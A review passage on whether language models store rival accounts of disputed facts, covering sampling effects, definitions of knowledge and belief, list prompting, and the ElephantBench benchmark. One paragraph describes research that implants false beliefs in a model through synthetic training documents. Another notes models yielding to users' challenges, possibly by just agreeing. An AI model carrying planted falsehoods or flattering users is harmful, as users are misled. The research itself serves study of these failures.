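Greedy decoding, which many of these studies use, can exaggerate or hide the effect of a new wording. Suppose the new wording raises the probability of the 27th from 48% to 52% and lowers that of the 26th by the same amount. The greedy answer changes even though the probabilities barely moved. A much larger rise, from 5% to 45%, wouldn't change the greedy answer if the 26th remained more likely. Repeated sampling with each wording would show the approximate size of both changes.

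Even when rewording a question really changes the distribution of a model's answers, the cause may be a hint in the new wording. Pythia-12B wrongly named baseball as the sport of José García Castro, but correctly named soccer when the question used his other name, Pepillo II. The model may have learned the fact under that name, or "Pepillo II" may look like a footballer's nickname. Yes-or-no questions give a stronger hint because they contain the answer.

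One way to test the effect of hints is to suggest a false answer that no source reports. For Mother Teresa's birthday, 25 August is a good comparison because, like 27 August, it is one day from 26 August. The table gives invented results for two models, with 20 samples per prompt.

| Prompt | Model that learned both dates | Model that learned only the 26th and follows hints |
|---|---|---|
| "When was Mother Teresa born?" | 27th: 5, 25th: 0 | 27th: 0, 25th: 0 |
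| "What is Mother Teresa's date of birth?" | 27th: 8, 25th: 0 | 27th: 0, 25th: 0 |
| The same, after "I think it was the 27th" | 27th: 17, 25th: 0 | 27th: 15, 25th: 0 |
| The same, after "I think it was the 25th" | 27th: 6, 25th: 2 | 27th: 0, 25th: 15 |

The two models would look much the same from the third row alone. But the first model gives the 27th without any suggestion and mostly rejects the 25th when it is suggested, whereas the second accepts either date.

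The new prompt may also change the question, for example from the date to the "reported" dates. Even in Faghih and colleagues' carefully checked set, people judged that 2% to 8% of the paraphrase pairs were not exactly the same question, which could explain a few of the changed answers.

Most of the studies above can't distinguish a second account from an ordinary error, because they grade answers against a single reference answer. A more direct test is to ask for every account, as Pan and colleagues do, or to describe the subject through clues instead of naming it.

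## What it means for a model to hold an answer

Suppose we ask a model for Mother Teresa's date of birth a hundred times, and it usually answers "26 August 1910" but answers 27 August a few times. Whether it holds the 27th as an answer depends on what "hold" means. Researchers have used several definitions, usually of the word "know", and a model can hold an answer under one but not another. The table lists four definitions, roughly from weakest to strongest. A fair wording asks for the fact without hinting at the answer.

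| Reading | What would count as holding the 27th |
|---|---|
| The model can produce the answer | The 27th appears in at least one response |
| It ranks the answer above rivals | The 27th scores higher than every other date |
| It gives the answer under every fair wording | Most responses to each wording give the 27th |
| It treats the answer as true | It also says that she was born on a Saturday, and rejects the 26th |

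### Producing the answer

The weakest reading needs a cut-off, because a model has a small chance of producing almost any text. With repeated sampling, the number of draws sets the cut-off. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses rank instead. Its measure, Hits@k, is the share of questions for which the reference answer matches one of the model's k most likely tokens. With k above 1, this can count a question where the model names Seattle as the capital of Washington state but also gives the right answer, Olympia, a high probability. On questions from the database DBpedia, Llama 3 8B scored 17.2% on Hits@1 and 57.9% on Hits@5.

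These scores probably overstate what the model has stored, because a token matches if it shares just three consecutive characters with the reference answer. "August" would match both of Mother Teresa's dates, so a model that had learned only the month would get credit for the 26th and the 27th. Tao and colleagues' experiment in which they stopped the model from answering "unsure" gives a better indication of how many questions it can answer correctly. Llama 3 70B's accuracy on questions about DBpedia's most popular subjects rose only from 11.2% to 23.0%, although it had scored 92.1% on those questions with k at 100.

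### Ranking the answer above its rivals

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge by comparing answers. Take a question with a set $A$ of correct answers (different ways of writing the same one) and a set $W$ of plausible wrong ones, and let $S$ be any score that the model can provide for an answer. The model's knowledge is the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

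$$K = \frac{1}{|A|\,|W|} \sum_{a \in A} \sum_{w \in W} \mathbb{1}\left[S(a) > S(w)\right]$$

A stricter measure, $K^*$, is 1 if the model ranks every pair correctly and 0 otherwise. The full definition also averages $K$ over all paraphrases of the question, but the experiments used one wording per question to save computation.

The result depends on where the score comes from. Three of the scores use only the model's output probabilities: the probability of the whole answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model outputs "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The fourth comes from a probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity. Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on other questions, mostly ones the model answered correctly.

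One of their questions is which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Google's Gemma 2 9B had six candidate answers to rank. The judge accepted two, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and rejected four, which gives eight pairs of one accepted and one rejected answer.

| Score | Top answer | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | BMW | 3 of 8 |
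| Probability adjusted for length | BMW | 2 of 8 |
| Asking whether the answer is true | BMW Group and Volvo Buses, tied | 5 of 8 |
| Probe | Volvo Buses | 8 of 8 |

The study covered about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, chosen because they are hard to guess and have a single answer. Three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each answered every question 1,000 times at temperature 1, and an LLM judge graded the answers. When the reference answer never appeared, which happened on 64% of questions on average, the researchers added it to the candidates by hand.

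The probe found more knowledge than any of the output-based scores for every model and every type of question. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma. Gekhman and colleagues call this gap hidden knowledge. The best output-based score always came from asking the model whether an answer was true, so models often recognised answers that they were unlikely to write.

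In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 tries. The figure was 7.2% on a stricter count that also required that no other form of the correct answer had appeared. A model can therefore rank an answer first without being able to produce it in practice, so the order of the four readings is only rough.

Some of these cases could be luck, because a random ranking would put one correct answer above four wrong ones a fifth of the time. Luck is unlikely, though, when 1,000 draws have produced dozens of different names. The way the candidates were collected may also have made the probe's task easier. The reference answer is always a real name, while some of the sampled wrong answers may be invented, and a classifier could detect that difference without any information about the fact.

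The probe was only modestly useful for choosing answers. Selecting the answer it scored highest among the 1,000 samples gave an average accuracy of 23.7%, compared with 21.2% for greedy decoding. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the missing reference answers had been added to the candidates, but that requires already knowing the correct answers.

### Giving the answer under every wording

Calderon and colleagues use only a model's responses, so their definitions also work for commercial models whose internal workings are private. They distinguish between a fact that a model has encoded and one that it knows. For a question $q$ with $c_q$ correct and $i_q$ incorrect responses, the grade is

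$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q}.$$

A model encodes a fact if its grade is above 0.5 on at least one task that resembles its training text. It knows the fact if its grade is above 0.5 on every ordinary question about that fact. The argument for these definitions is that one success shows that a fact is stored, while real knowledge shouldn't depend on how someone asks.

The WikiProfile benchmark has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions for each. Two questions test encoding by giving the model the article up to the point where the answer appears, typically about 100 words, and asking it to finish the sentence or answer a question. Four test knowledge, two in the direction the article states the fact (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two in reverse (which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?). The last four are multiple-choice versions.

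Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions and checked them with Google Search. If any question about a fact had more than one answer, the pipeline dropped the fact and all its questions. Thirteen models then answered each question eight times, with and without thinking (reasoning written before the answer), which produced more than four million graded responses.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, the models failed to recall 25% to 33% of them (26% to 34% in the paper's results section). With thinking, they failed on 11% to 12%. Larger models mainly encoded more facts. Between the 1-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 3, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85% to 23%, while recall failures made up a growing share of the remaining errors.

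Models struggled with rare facts mainly because they couldn't recall what they had encoded. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. Of the facts it encoded, it could recall 84.6% of the popular ones without thinking but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Models also did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones (74% against 82.9% for GPT-5), but not when they could choose the answer from a list.

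With thinking, reasoning models recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and no more than 20% of the facts they had not encoded. The difference suggests that thinking mostly helps a model reach stored facts, since guessing or working out the answer should have helped with both groups.

The definitions account for some of the gap between encoding and recall. Suppose a model has the same 90% chance of passing every question, and the results are independent. It would encode $1 - 0.1^2$, or 99%, of facts, because it needs to pass only one of two tasks. It would know $0.9^4$, or 66%, of them, because it needs to pass all four questions. Requiring four passes also magnifies differences between popular and rare facts. Pass rates of 96% and 89% on single questions would produce recall rates of about 85% and 63%. Results for the same fact are surely not independent,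 so the real effect is smaller.

Calderon and colleagues found no significant overall difference between questions worded like the article and natural rephrasings. This can be consistent with the studies in which rewording changed many answers, because gains on some facts can cancel out losses on others.

### Treating the answer as true

A model might give the 27th under every wording and still not use that date in its other answers. On the strongest reading, the model holds the date only if it also shapes those other answers, which is close to what philosophers mean by belief. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe two main schools of thought on belief. Interpretationists say that a system has beliefs if attributing beliefs to it best explains its behaviour. Representationalists also require internal states of the right kind.

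Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look inside the model. They set four standards for an internal state that marks statements as true or false:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right about facts that the model should have learned.
- Coherence: it gives matching verdicts on rephrased statements and opposite verdicts on a statement and its negation.
- Uniformity: it works in the same way for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
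- Use: the model relies on it to produce output, so altering it changes what the model writes.

A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree, and none is sufficient by itself. In earlier work, the same two philosophers examined probes that other researchers had trained for accuracy alone. The probes were right more than 80% of the time on common facts, but only 40% to 60% of the time once the test included negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Many other properties correlate with truth on ordinary test questions, such as being believed by most Westerners. This is a serious problem for disputed facts, because a probe that actually measures how often people repeat a claim would look accurate on settled facts but give a high score to a false date that many websites have copied.

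Sceptics object that a language model only predicts words, so it can't believe anything. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a model is trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, for example, and humans came to track the truth about some things because that helped them reproduce. Their reply shows only that models could have beliefs, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that models may turn out to have no state that meets the standards for belief.

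Goldstein and Levinstein call instability in a model's answers "potentially the most serious threat" to the view that models have beliefs and desires. They offer two possible replies. Each conversation might create a separate agent with its own beliefs, or a stable goal such as pleasing the user might lead a model to say things it doesn't believe. The second reply doesn't explain why a model gives different birth dates in response to the same prompt, since the user and the goal are the same each time. The first reply can explain this, but it implies that a random choice between "26" and "27" in the date can determine what an agent believes.

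Josh Batson of Anthropic argues that we shouldn't expect a model to have one underlying view. In The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"*, he compares a model to a book that praises pizza on one page and pasta on another, and says it makes no sense to ask what the book really thinks. Anthropic found that Claude uses one mechanism to state that bananas are yellow and another, unconnected one to confirm that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true. If birth dates work the same way, a model could give one date for a person's birth and confirm a different one as correct.

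*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) argues that methods for reading beliefs from a model's internal states are too fragile, and that research should start from behaviour. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) takes this approach with nine models and 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to screen a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which way a social science experiment came out. It uses 16 prompts for each case, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet, and tests whether a single number, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, can predict the model's responses.

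For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The probabilities that the best models stated when asked captured more than 90% of their predictable behaviour. Weaker models were much less consistent, and often needed better evidence to make the same choice when it was described as a bet. This inconsistency may help explain why *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) reports a mismatch between what models say and what they do.

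The beliefs also changed as models reasoned. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several separate pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. This somewhat supports the idea that separate conversations can have separate beliefs, though they still had much in common. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. Their tests involved judgements under uncertainty rather than recalled facts.

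A model can treat a false answer as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on tens of thousands of invented documents supporting a false claim, such as that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F. They asked it to do related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or drafting a bakery's maintenance budget. The model used the false claim in these tasks and usually defended it through a four-turn debate with another model. When the false claim came from a prompt instead of training, the model used it but often gave it up when challenged.

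Training worked less well for claims that contradict basic science. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it. The false birth date for Mother Teresa is much more plausible, so a model could probably learn to consistently treat it as true.

Language models can abandon even well-established facts during a conversation. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) challenged models on science, history, geography, biology and mathematics. Most failed to keep a stable view of the world, and newer models held out longer but eventually gave in too. The researchers conclude that current models lack the core commitments that people have. Some of the models may only have been agreeing with the user, though, so a better test would also check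 whether they use the new claim in other tasks.

### Applying the definitions to two rival accounts

None of these definitions was designed for a fact with two accounts. Under Calderon and colleagues' threshold, a model can know at most one of the accounts, because if each response gives a single date, the shares for the 26th and the 27th can't both exceed 50%. A model that gives the 26th in 60% of responses and the 27th in 40% may know the 26th, but its answers of the 27th count as errors.

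Such a model will often fail to count as knowing either date. Each question gets eight responses, and a date must appear in at least five of them to pass. The table shows how often the 26th would pass if the model had the same chance of giving it in every response to every question.

| Share of responses giving the 26th | Passes one question | Passes all four |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 59% | 12% |
| 70% | 81% | 42% |
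| 80% | 94% | 79% |
| 90% | 99% | 98% |

A model that has learned both accounts can therefore look like one with poor recall. This matters little for WikiProfile, whose facts have single answers, but it would matter if someone applied the method to ElephantBench. A 20% threshold would count both dates as known in the 60–40 case, but it would also count any mistake that appeared in more than 20% of responses.

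The rule for encoding is looser, requiring only one success in any suitable context. If a model answers "the 26th" after the opening of IMDb's page and "the 27th" after the opening of the Poem of Quotes page, both dates count as encoded. WikiProfile takes its context for each fact from a single Wikipedia article, so a researcher testing for both dates would have to add a passage from a source for each.

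Pair ranking has a different limitation, because its result depends entirely on which answer someone has labeled correct. If a model ranks the 26th first, the 27th second, and the 24th, 25th and 28th below them, the result is better when the 26th is labeled correct than when the 27th is.

| Labelled correct | Pairs ranked correctly | $K$ |
|---|---|---|
| 26th only | 4 of 4 | 1 |
| 27th only | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
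| Both | 6 of 6 | 1 |

If the researcher labels both dates correct, the measure can show that a model ranks two accounts above unsupported dates. But the researcher can't use it to find a second account they don't already have. It also ignores the size of the differences in probability, so the 27th could get a full score with a probability of 0.2% if the other three dates had 0.1% each.

Degrees of belief fit rival accounts better. A model that gives the 26th a 70% chance of being right and the 27th a 30% chance has one coherent but uncertain view. This is different from answering "the 27th" in 30% of responses, which a model could do while expressing complete confidence in whichever date it wrote.

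### Two dates, or knowledge of a disagreement

A model can hold both dates without having the information that sources disagree. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, offer a way to describe this. In their example, a man called Jack can say which apartment Beatrice Ogden lives in, but can't name the person who lives in that apartment. A yes or no to whether he has the information would wrongly predict his response to one of the two questions, so they list what he can recall in each situation. Here is an invented list like theirs for a model.

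| Situation | What the model can recall |
|---|---|
| Someone asks when Mother Teresa was born | 26 August |
| The model continues a biography from a quotations site | 27 August |
| Someone asks whether sources disagree about the date | Nothing relevant |

The philosophy paper *Seeing and believing* similarly describes human belief as separate systems that guide behaviour in different contexts. Elga and Rayo warn against dividing situations too finely. A list with a row for every possible prompt would repeat the model's answers without explaining them.

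The fact that sources disagree is separate from the two dates, and a model has to learn it from text that mentions both or infer it by combining them. Thinking might help with the inference, but Calderon and colleagues tested thinking only on facts with one answer. A model can also hold this fact without treating both dates as true. Mother Teresa was born on 26 August, and it is also true that some sources say she was born on 27 August. A model that treats the 26th as true and has also learned that some sources give the 27th can give both dates without contradicting itself.

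Conversely, a model may write that sources differ even when it cannot name a second date, because cautious phrases like this are common in its training text. Asking for the competing dates would reveal this in some cases, but the model could still make one up. A useful control is to ask about the date of Mother Teresa's death, which is well documented as 5 September 1997. If the model reports a disagreement there too, its claim about her birth is weak evidence that it has learned of a real dispute.

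## Asking a model for every account it knows

The most direct way to find a model's second answer is to ask for it. Asking for several answers can draw out one that repeated sampling would almost never produce, because the model can give it without dropping its first answer. But a model that has only one answer may invent another to fill the list.

### Ranked guesses

In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked models including GPT-4 for their best guesses at the answer to a question and the probability that each guess was correct. They wanted to improve calibration, not to collect alternative answers. Psychologists had found that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives, and the study tested whether language models do too.

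It used expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The usual formula is

$$ECE = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\right|,$$

where $B_m$ is the $m$th group and $N$ is the total number of answers. If a model states 90% confidence in ten answers and gets seven right, the error for that group is 0.2. The table shows GPT-4's error on questions about trivia (TriviaQA), science (SciQ) and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA).

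| Guesses requested | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.140 | 0.315 |
| 4 | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

Asking for more guesses helped on science and misconceptions but not on trivia, where GPT-4's error was already small. Tian and colleagues scored only the guess with the highest probability, so the results don't show whether the other guesses were any good.

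Jhang (2026) notes in the review *Hearsay or Fact?* that the stated probabilities often add up to more than 100%. Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, therefore told models to list every possible answer with probabilities that sum to 100%. The list could include "None of the above", to cover answers the model couldn't name. On open-ended questions, GPT-4.1's calibration error was 0.10 with this method and 0.19 with two ranked guesses. Removing "None of the above" raised the error to 0.13 for GPT-4.1, and from 0.33 to 0.50 for a much smaller Qwen3 model.

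Probabilities should sum to 1 only if exactly one answer can be right. Mother Teresa has only one birth date, but some sources give the 26th and others the 27th, so the probabilities that each date appears in a source can sum to more than 1. A model could sensibly give the 27th a 1% chance of being her birth date and a 99% chance of appearing in some source. If the prompt asks only for the first probability, a reader can't tell a well-documented mistake from a date the model made up. The prompt in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) asks for a separate confidence in each answer and doesn't require them to sum to 1.

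Asking for a list can change a model's estimates as well as reveal them. Jhang asked models for the probability of everyday hypotheses before and after giving them a new piece of information. In all 15 model set-ups, asking for five weighted estimates instead of one produced fewer extreme probabilities. In some, the estimates also changed much less in response to the new information.

Training may make alternatives harder to draw out. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses, and usually reward a single correct answer. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, argue that this concentrates a model's probability on one answer even when others are plausible. They instead trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to list $K$ different answers, with a reward for each one that belonged to the set of correct answers $Y^*$:

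$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}\left[a_i \in Y^*\right]$$

On a test of medical diagnosis, this model's lists contained an average of 0.79 correct answers, compared with 0.62 for sets of separate responses from a model trained on single answers. But the first answer on the list was right 42% of the time, compared with 50% for a response from the single-answer model.

On a second test, which left out some of the text needed to answer each question, the average rose from 0.17 to 0.27 and the first answer was no less accurate. Asking the single-answer model for a list raised the average to 0.23, so more than half of the gain came from the prompt.

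### How a model writes a list

In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) examined the internal computations of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B as they listed three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. In each of a model's 32 layers, attention copies information from one token's position to another, and a feed-forward network then processes each position separately.

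To see what each part contributed, they took its output $z$ and multiplied it by $U$, the matrix that the model uses after its last layer to turn internal numbers into a score for each token:

$$\text{scores} = U \cdot \text{LayerNorm}(z)$$

LayerNorm puts the numbers on a standard scale. A positive score means the part makes a token more likely, and a negative score means less likely.

Asked for three songs by Ed Sheeran, Llama listed "Shape of You", "Thinking Out Loud" and "Photograph". After the first song, the process works roughly like this:

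1. In the middle layers, attention copies information about Ed Sheeran to the position where the next song will go.
2. The feed-forward networks use it to raise the scores of all three songs, including "Shape of You".
3. From about layer 28, attention picks up "Shape of You" from the list and lowers its score, and the feed-forward networks strengthen the effect.
4. In the final layers, the scores of the remaining songs rise further, and "Thinking Out Loud" comes out highest.

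Yan and Jia call this promoting and then suppressing. They tested it by adding noise to the tokens for the artist or the earlier songs, then restoring parts of the model's normal activity. Restoration changed the probability of the expected answer by up to about 55 percentage points in both cases, so the model relies on both sets of tokens. When they blocked attention to the earlier answers, the feed-forward networks also promoted new answers less. An answer already on the list therefore lowers its own score and raises the scores of other correct answers.

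This suggests why a list can reveal an answer that single responses hide. Suppose a model gives the 26th a probability of 95%, the 27th 4% and all other dates 1%. If suppression removed the 26th completely and left the other dates in proportion, the chance that the 27th comes next would be

$$\frac{0.04}{1 - 0.95} = 80\%.$$

A date that appears in one response out of 25 would likely be the second entry. But a model that has learned only the 26th and spreads the remaining 5% over guesses would also list one of those guesses second. A second entry is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned a second account, unless the prompt lets it stop at one.

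The mechanism may work differently for disputed facts, because two birth dates for one person can't both be correct, as three songs by one artist can. Yan and Jia studied only lists in which all three entries were correct, which excluded about 30% of the country lists and 85% to 90% of the others. They tracked only the first token of each answer, which wouldn't distinguish "August 26" from "August 27". They used one prompt per model and topic, and caution that their way of reading the scores is less reliable in early layers.

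### Finding disagreements on the web

Testing whether a model reports every account requires questions whose accounts are already known. For ElephantBench (August 2026), Pan and colleagues looked for existing disagreements in a public collection of low-exposure web pages, which developers are less likely to repeat or give extra weight in training than sources such as Wikipedia.

Comparing every page with every other would have taken too many calls to a language model. A model therefore labelled each page by discipline, field and subfield, and the comparison covered only pages with the same label. If $B_k$ is the set of pages with label $k$, the number of pairs falls from $\binom{n}{2}$ for all $n$ pages to

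$$\sum_k \binom{|B_k|}{2}.$$

This left at most 6.6% of the possible pairs. It would miss a disagreement between two pages with different labels, such as a biography and a religious history that give different dates for the same birth.

For each remaining pair, a model read both pages and decided whether they supported or contradicted each other. A contradiction had to involve two values for the same attribute of the same subject, and the model had to quote the passage supporting each value. The results formed a graph with pages as points and agreements or conflicts as the lines between them. A model then wrote questions from each conflict and the pages connected to it, with instructions not to reveal an answer or mention that sources disagreed.

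Next, an automated search looked for independent support for each value. It rejected pages about a different person or event with the same name, and pages that only repeated the original text. If either value had no independent support, the question was dropped. Finally, three of the paper's authors, all graduate researchers, checked the remaining questions and removed duplicates, unsafe content and questions that didn't match their answers.

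The judge gives full credit to a response that covers every reference answer and partial credit to one that covers at least one but not all. A response that covers none, or that endorses a contradictory value, gets no credit. The shares of questions in these categories are complete recall $C$, partial recall $P$ and failed recall $F$, which add up to 1. A fourth figure, conditional completeness, leaves out the failures:

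$$K = \frac{C}{C + P}$$

$K$ measures how often a model gives every account when it gives at least one. A model with 20% complete, 20% partial and 60% failed recall has the same $K$ as one with 45%, 45% and 10%, although the second recalls far more facts.

### What the models recalled

Pan and colleagues report that the best of the 32 models, the open-weight Kimi K3, gave every verified account on 52.4% of the questions, gave one account but omitted another on 45.2%, and gave none on 2.4%. Its conditional completeness, the share of questions with at least one verified account given on which it gave them all, was about 54%. If the benchmark had accepted either account as a full answer, the same responses would have scored 97.6%.

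Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 50.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 third with 50.2%. Most models did much worse. The averages for different types of disagreement imply that the average model gave every account on about 25% of the questions.

Larger models had complete recall more often, but many of their gains were in partial recall. In one family of open-weight models, partial recall rose from 17% to 59% as the models grew, because for many facts on which the smallest model had failed, the larger ones gave one account. A conventional benchmark could count much of that increase as complete success.

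Reasoning before the answer raised complete recall by 14 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and by 13 for its open model GPT-OSS-120B. This suggests that without reasoning, these models omitted many accounts they had stored. Reasoning may also have made them more willing to mention a doubtful second value.

The gains were much smaller for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, at 0.7 to 4.4 points for those with 9 billion parameters or more. Complete recall fell by 0.6 points for the 2-billion-parameter model and 0.4 points for the 4-billion one. Pan and colleagues see this as a sign that reasoning can suppress the less prominent account in small models. But the net losses were only about seven and four questions, and these models were sampled at temperature 1, so chance could easily explain them.

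Individual responses show how reasoning could lead a model to omit an account it would otherwise give. Without reasoning, the 4-billion-parameter model gave 5 August 1962 as the date of Marilyn Monroe's death and included the 4th as the date in some accounts. With reasoning, it gave only the 5th, and its response included the claim that no reputable source gives another date.

The type of disagreement made a large difference.

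| Cause of the disagreement | Questions | Underlying conflicts | Average complete recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement or estimation | 86 | 30 | 38.9% |
| Scope or definition | 459 | 175 | 30.5% |
| Changes over time or the boundaries of an event | 291 | 103 | 18.3% |
| Direct conflict between reports | 258 | 94 | 18.0% |

Models probably did best on estimates because articles on topics like a pandemic's death toll often give several figures together, while two news reports with different vote counts rarely mention each other. Reasoning helped most with changes over time, raising complete recall by an average of 4.1 points in 22 comparisons of the same model with and without reasoning. The average gains for the other types were 1.3 to 1.9 points, too small to rule out chance.

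Average complete recall varied even more by subject. It was 38.7% for people, organisations and events, but 12.0% for government and civic affairs and 6.2% for consumer products and services. For example, no model gave both reported prices, $4 and $7, for the Freedom 251, an Indian smartphone. Twenty-four gave one, usually $4, and eight gave neither.

Changing the temperature or the wording of the questions had little effect on average scores. The four models that ran at both temperature 0 and temperature 1 kept almost the same scores and the same ranking. Pan and colleagues also compared questions that name their subject with questions that describe it through clues, such as "the elite wildfire crew based in Prescott, Arizona". Across eight leading models, the average difference was 0.65 points (95% confidence interval −1.05 to 2.31). Four models did better with names and four with clues.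 Neither form is therefore likely to bring out more accounts in general, although answers to particular questions may still have changed.

Different models often recalled different accounts. Pan and colleagues measured this by calculating how well a perfect selector would score if it always chose the best response to each question. With Kimi K3 alone, it would score 52.4%. Adding models one at a time, most helpful first, raised the score to 81.2% after 23 models, and the other nine didn't raise it further. Every question received a verified account from at least one model, but on 206 questions no single model gave every account.

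The selector behind the 81.2% score needs the reference answers to choose, so a real system couldn't reach that score just by running all the models. Some of the gain may also come from more attempts. Sampling Kimi K3 23 times would show how much, but the published comparison uses one response from each model.

Pan and colleagues also tried a cheaper test that doesn't require the model to write a response. They inserted the verified answers into a short reply and calculated their perplexity, which is low when a model gives the text a high probability. If the answers contain $T$ tokens $a_1$ to $a_T$, then

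$$PPL = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(a_t \mid q, a_{<t})\right),$$

where $q$ is the question and $a_{<t}$ is the text before each token. In all four models tested, perplexity tended to be lowest for questions with complete recall and highest for those with failed recall.

Perplexity is useful for comparing large groups of questions, but it can hide a missing account because it averages over all the answers. Suppose each of two accounts is a single token. A model that gives them probabilities of 90% and 1% has a perplexity of 10.5, and so does a model that gives each about 9.5%. Scoring each account separately would show the difference.

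### Why models omit the second account

An account may be missing from a model's answer because it was rare in the training text. Most developers don't release that text, so Pan and colleagues counted the pages in their own web collection that supported each account, excluding pages used to write the question. They called the larger count $N_{maj}$ and the smaller one $N_{min}$.

Partial recall generally rose as the gap between the counts grew, and complete recall rose with $N_{min}$. To separate the effects of the two counts, they fitted a regression. It first takes the logarithm of each count, which reduces the influence of a few very common accounts, and puts it on a standard scale:

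$$z_{s} = \frac{\log(1 + N_{s}) - \mu_s}{\sigma_s}$$

Here $s$ is either the more common or the less common account, and $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the logged counts. The regression then predicts the share $Y$ of models with complete, partial or failed recall on a question:

$$Y = \alpha + \beta_{maj}\, z_{maj} + \beta_{min}\, z_{min} + \varepsilon$$

Each $\beta$ estimates how the share changes when one count rises by one standard deviation and the other stays the same. The table gives the results in percentage points.

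| Increase of one standard deviation | Complete | Partial | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages supporting the more common account | −4.0 | +14.2 | −10.2 |
| Pages supporting the less common account | +15.1 | −15.4 | +0.3 |

When more web pages give the common account, models fail less often but give more partial answers. Models give more complete answers when more pages give the less common account, though their failure rate hardly changes. Complete recall therefore depends more on how often the web repeats the less common account than on how often it covers the fact overall.

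These associations may not be causal. The web collection only approximates each model's training text, since developers may filter out some pages and repeat others. A widely reported second account is also more likely than a rare one to appear in reference works and on the same page as its rival, as when an encyclopedia gives both years for Frederick Douglass's birth. A model may learn about the disagreement from such a page without needing many separate mentions.

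The type of disagreement could also affect both the counts and the models' answers. Disputed estimates may attract more coverage than disputed vote totals and be easier for models to recall. The regression includes only the two counts, so it can't separate their effect from that of the type of disagreement. Controlled training on conflicting facts could, because a researcher would decide how often each account appears.

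### Omissions that may be good judgement

ElephantBench treats every omitted reference answer as incomplete recall, but some are better left out. For a question about how many members of a wildfire crew died near Yarnell, Arizona, in 2013, Pan and colleagues list both 18 and 19, although 19 died. Similarly, the Freedom 251 was named for its price of 251 rupees, then about $4. No model gave both $4 and the other reference answer, $7, which may be a mistake.

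Other pairs of reference answers don't conflict. The question about O.J. Simpson's prison sentence lists "33 years" and "9 years", and a judge sentenced him to 33 years with the possibility of parole after nine. A question about the vote to end debate on Chuck Hagel's nomination as US defence secretary lists 58–40 and 71–27, the results of two such votes the Senate held in February 2013. A model that describes both votes answers well, but one that gives only the successful vote hasn't overlooked a dispute.

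One question asks when the video game *Kingdom Hearts Re:coded* came out in Europe. The reference answers are 14 January 2011, from an article about the European release, and 11 January, the North American date, from an article about "the west". None of the 32 models gave both, but a model that gave only the 14th answered the question correctly. Pan and colleagues print four examples of shared blind spots, and in at least two of them, this one and the Dolce and Gabbana sentence, a partial answer may be better than a full one.

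Some questions are also badly worded. A question about the baseball player Mark Appel asks about a draft pick "in the provided sources", although models receive no sources. Its two reference answers come from different drafts, because the Pittsburgh Pirates picked Appel in 2012 and the Houston Astros picked him in 2013. Another question describes a Kremlin critic who drank radioactive tea, then asks for the cause of death and accepts "poisoning" as one answer.

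The verification process excludes many weaker cases. Every value needed support outside the original page, and people reviewed every question. Pan and colleagues also checked the four printed blind spots against further public sources and found that each reference answer accurately reflects a report. These checks are good evidence that someone published each value, but much weaker evidence that a careful answer should include it.

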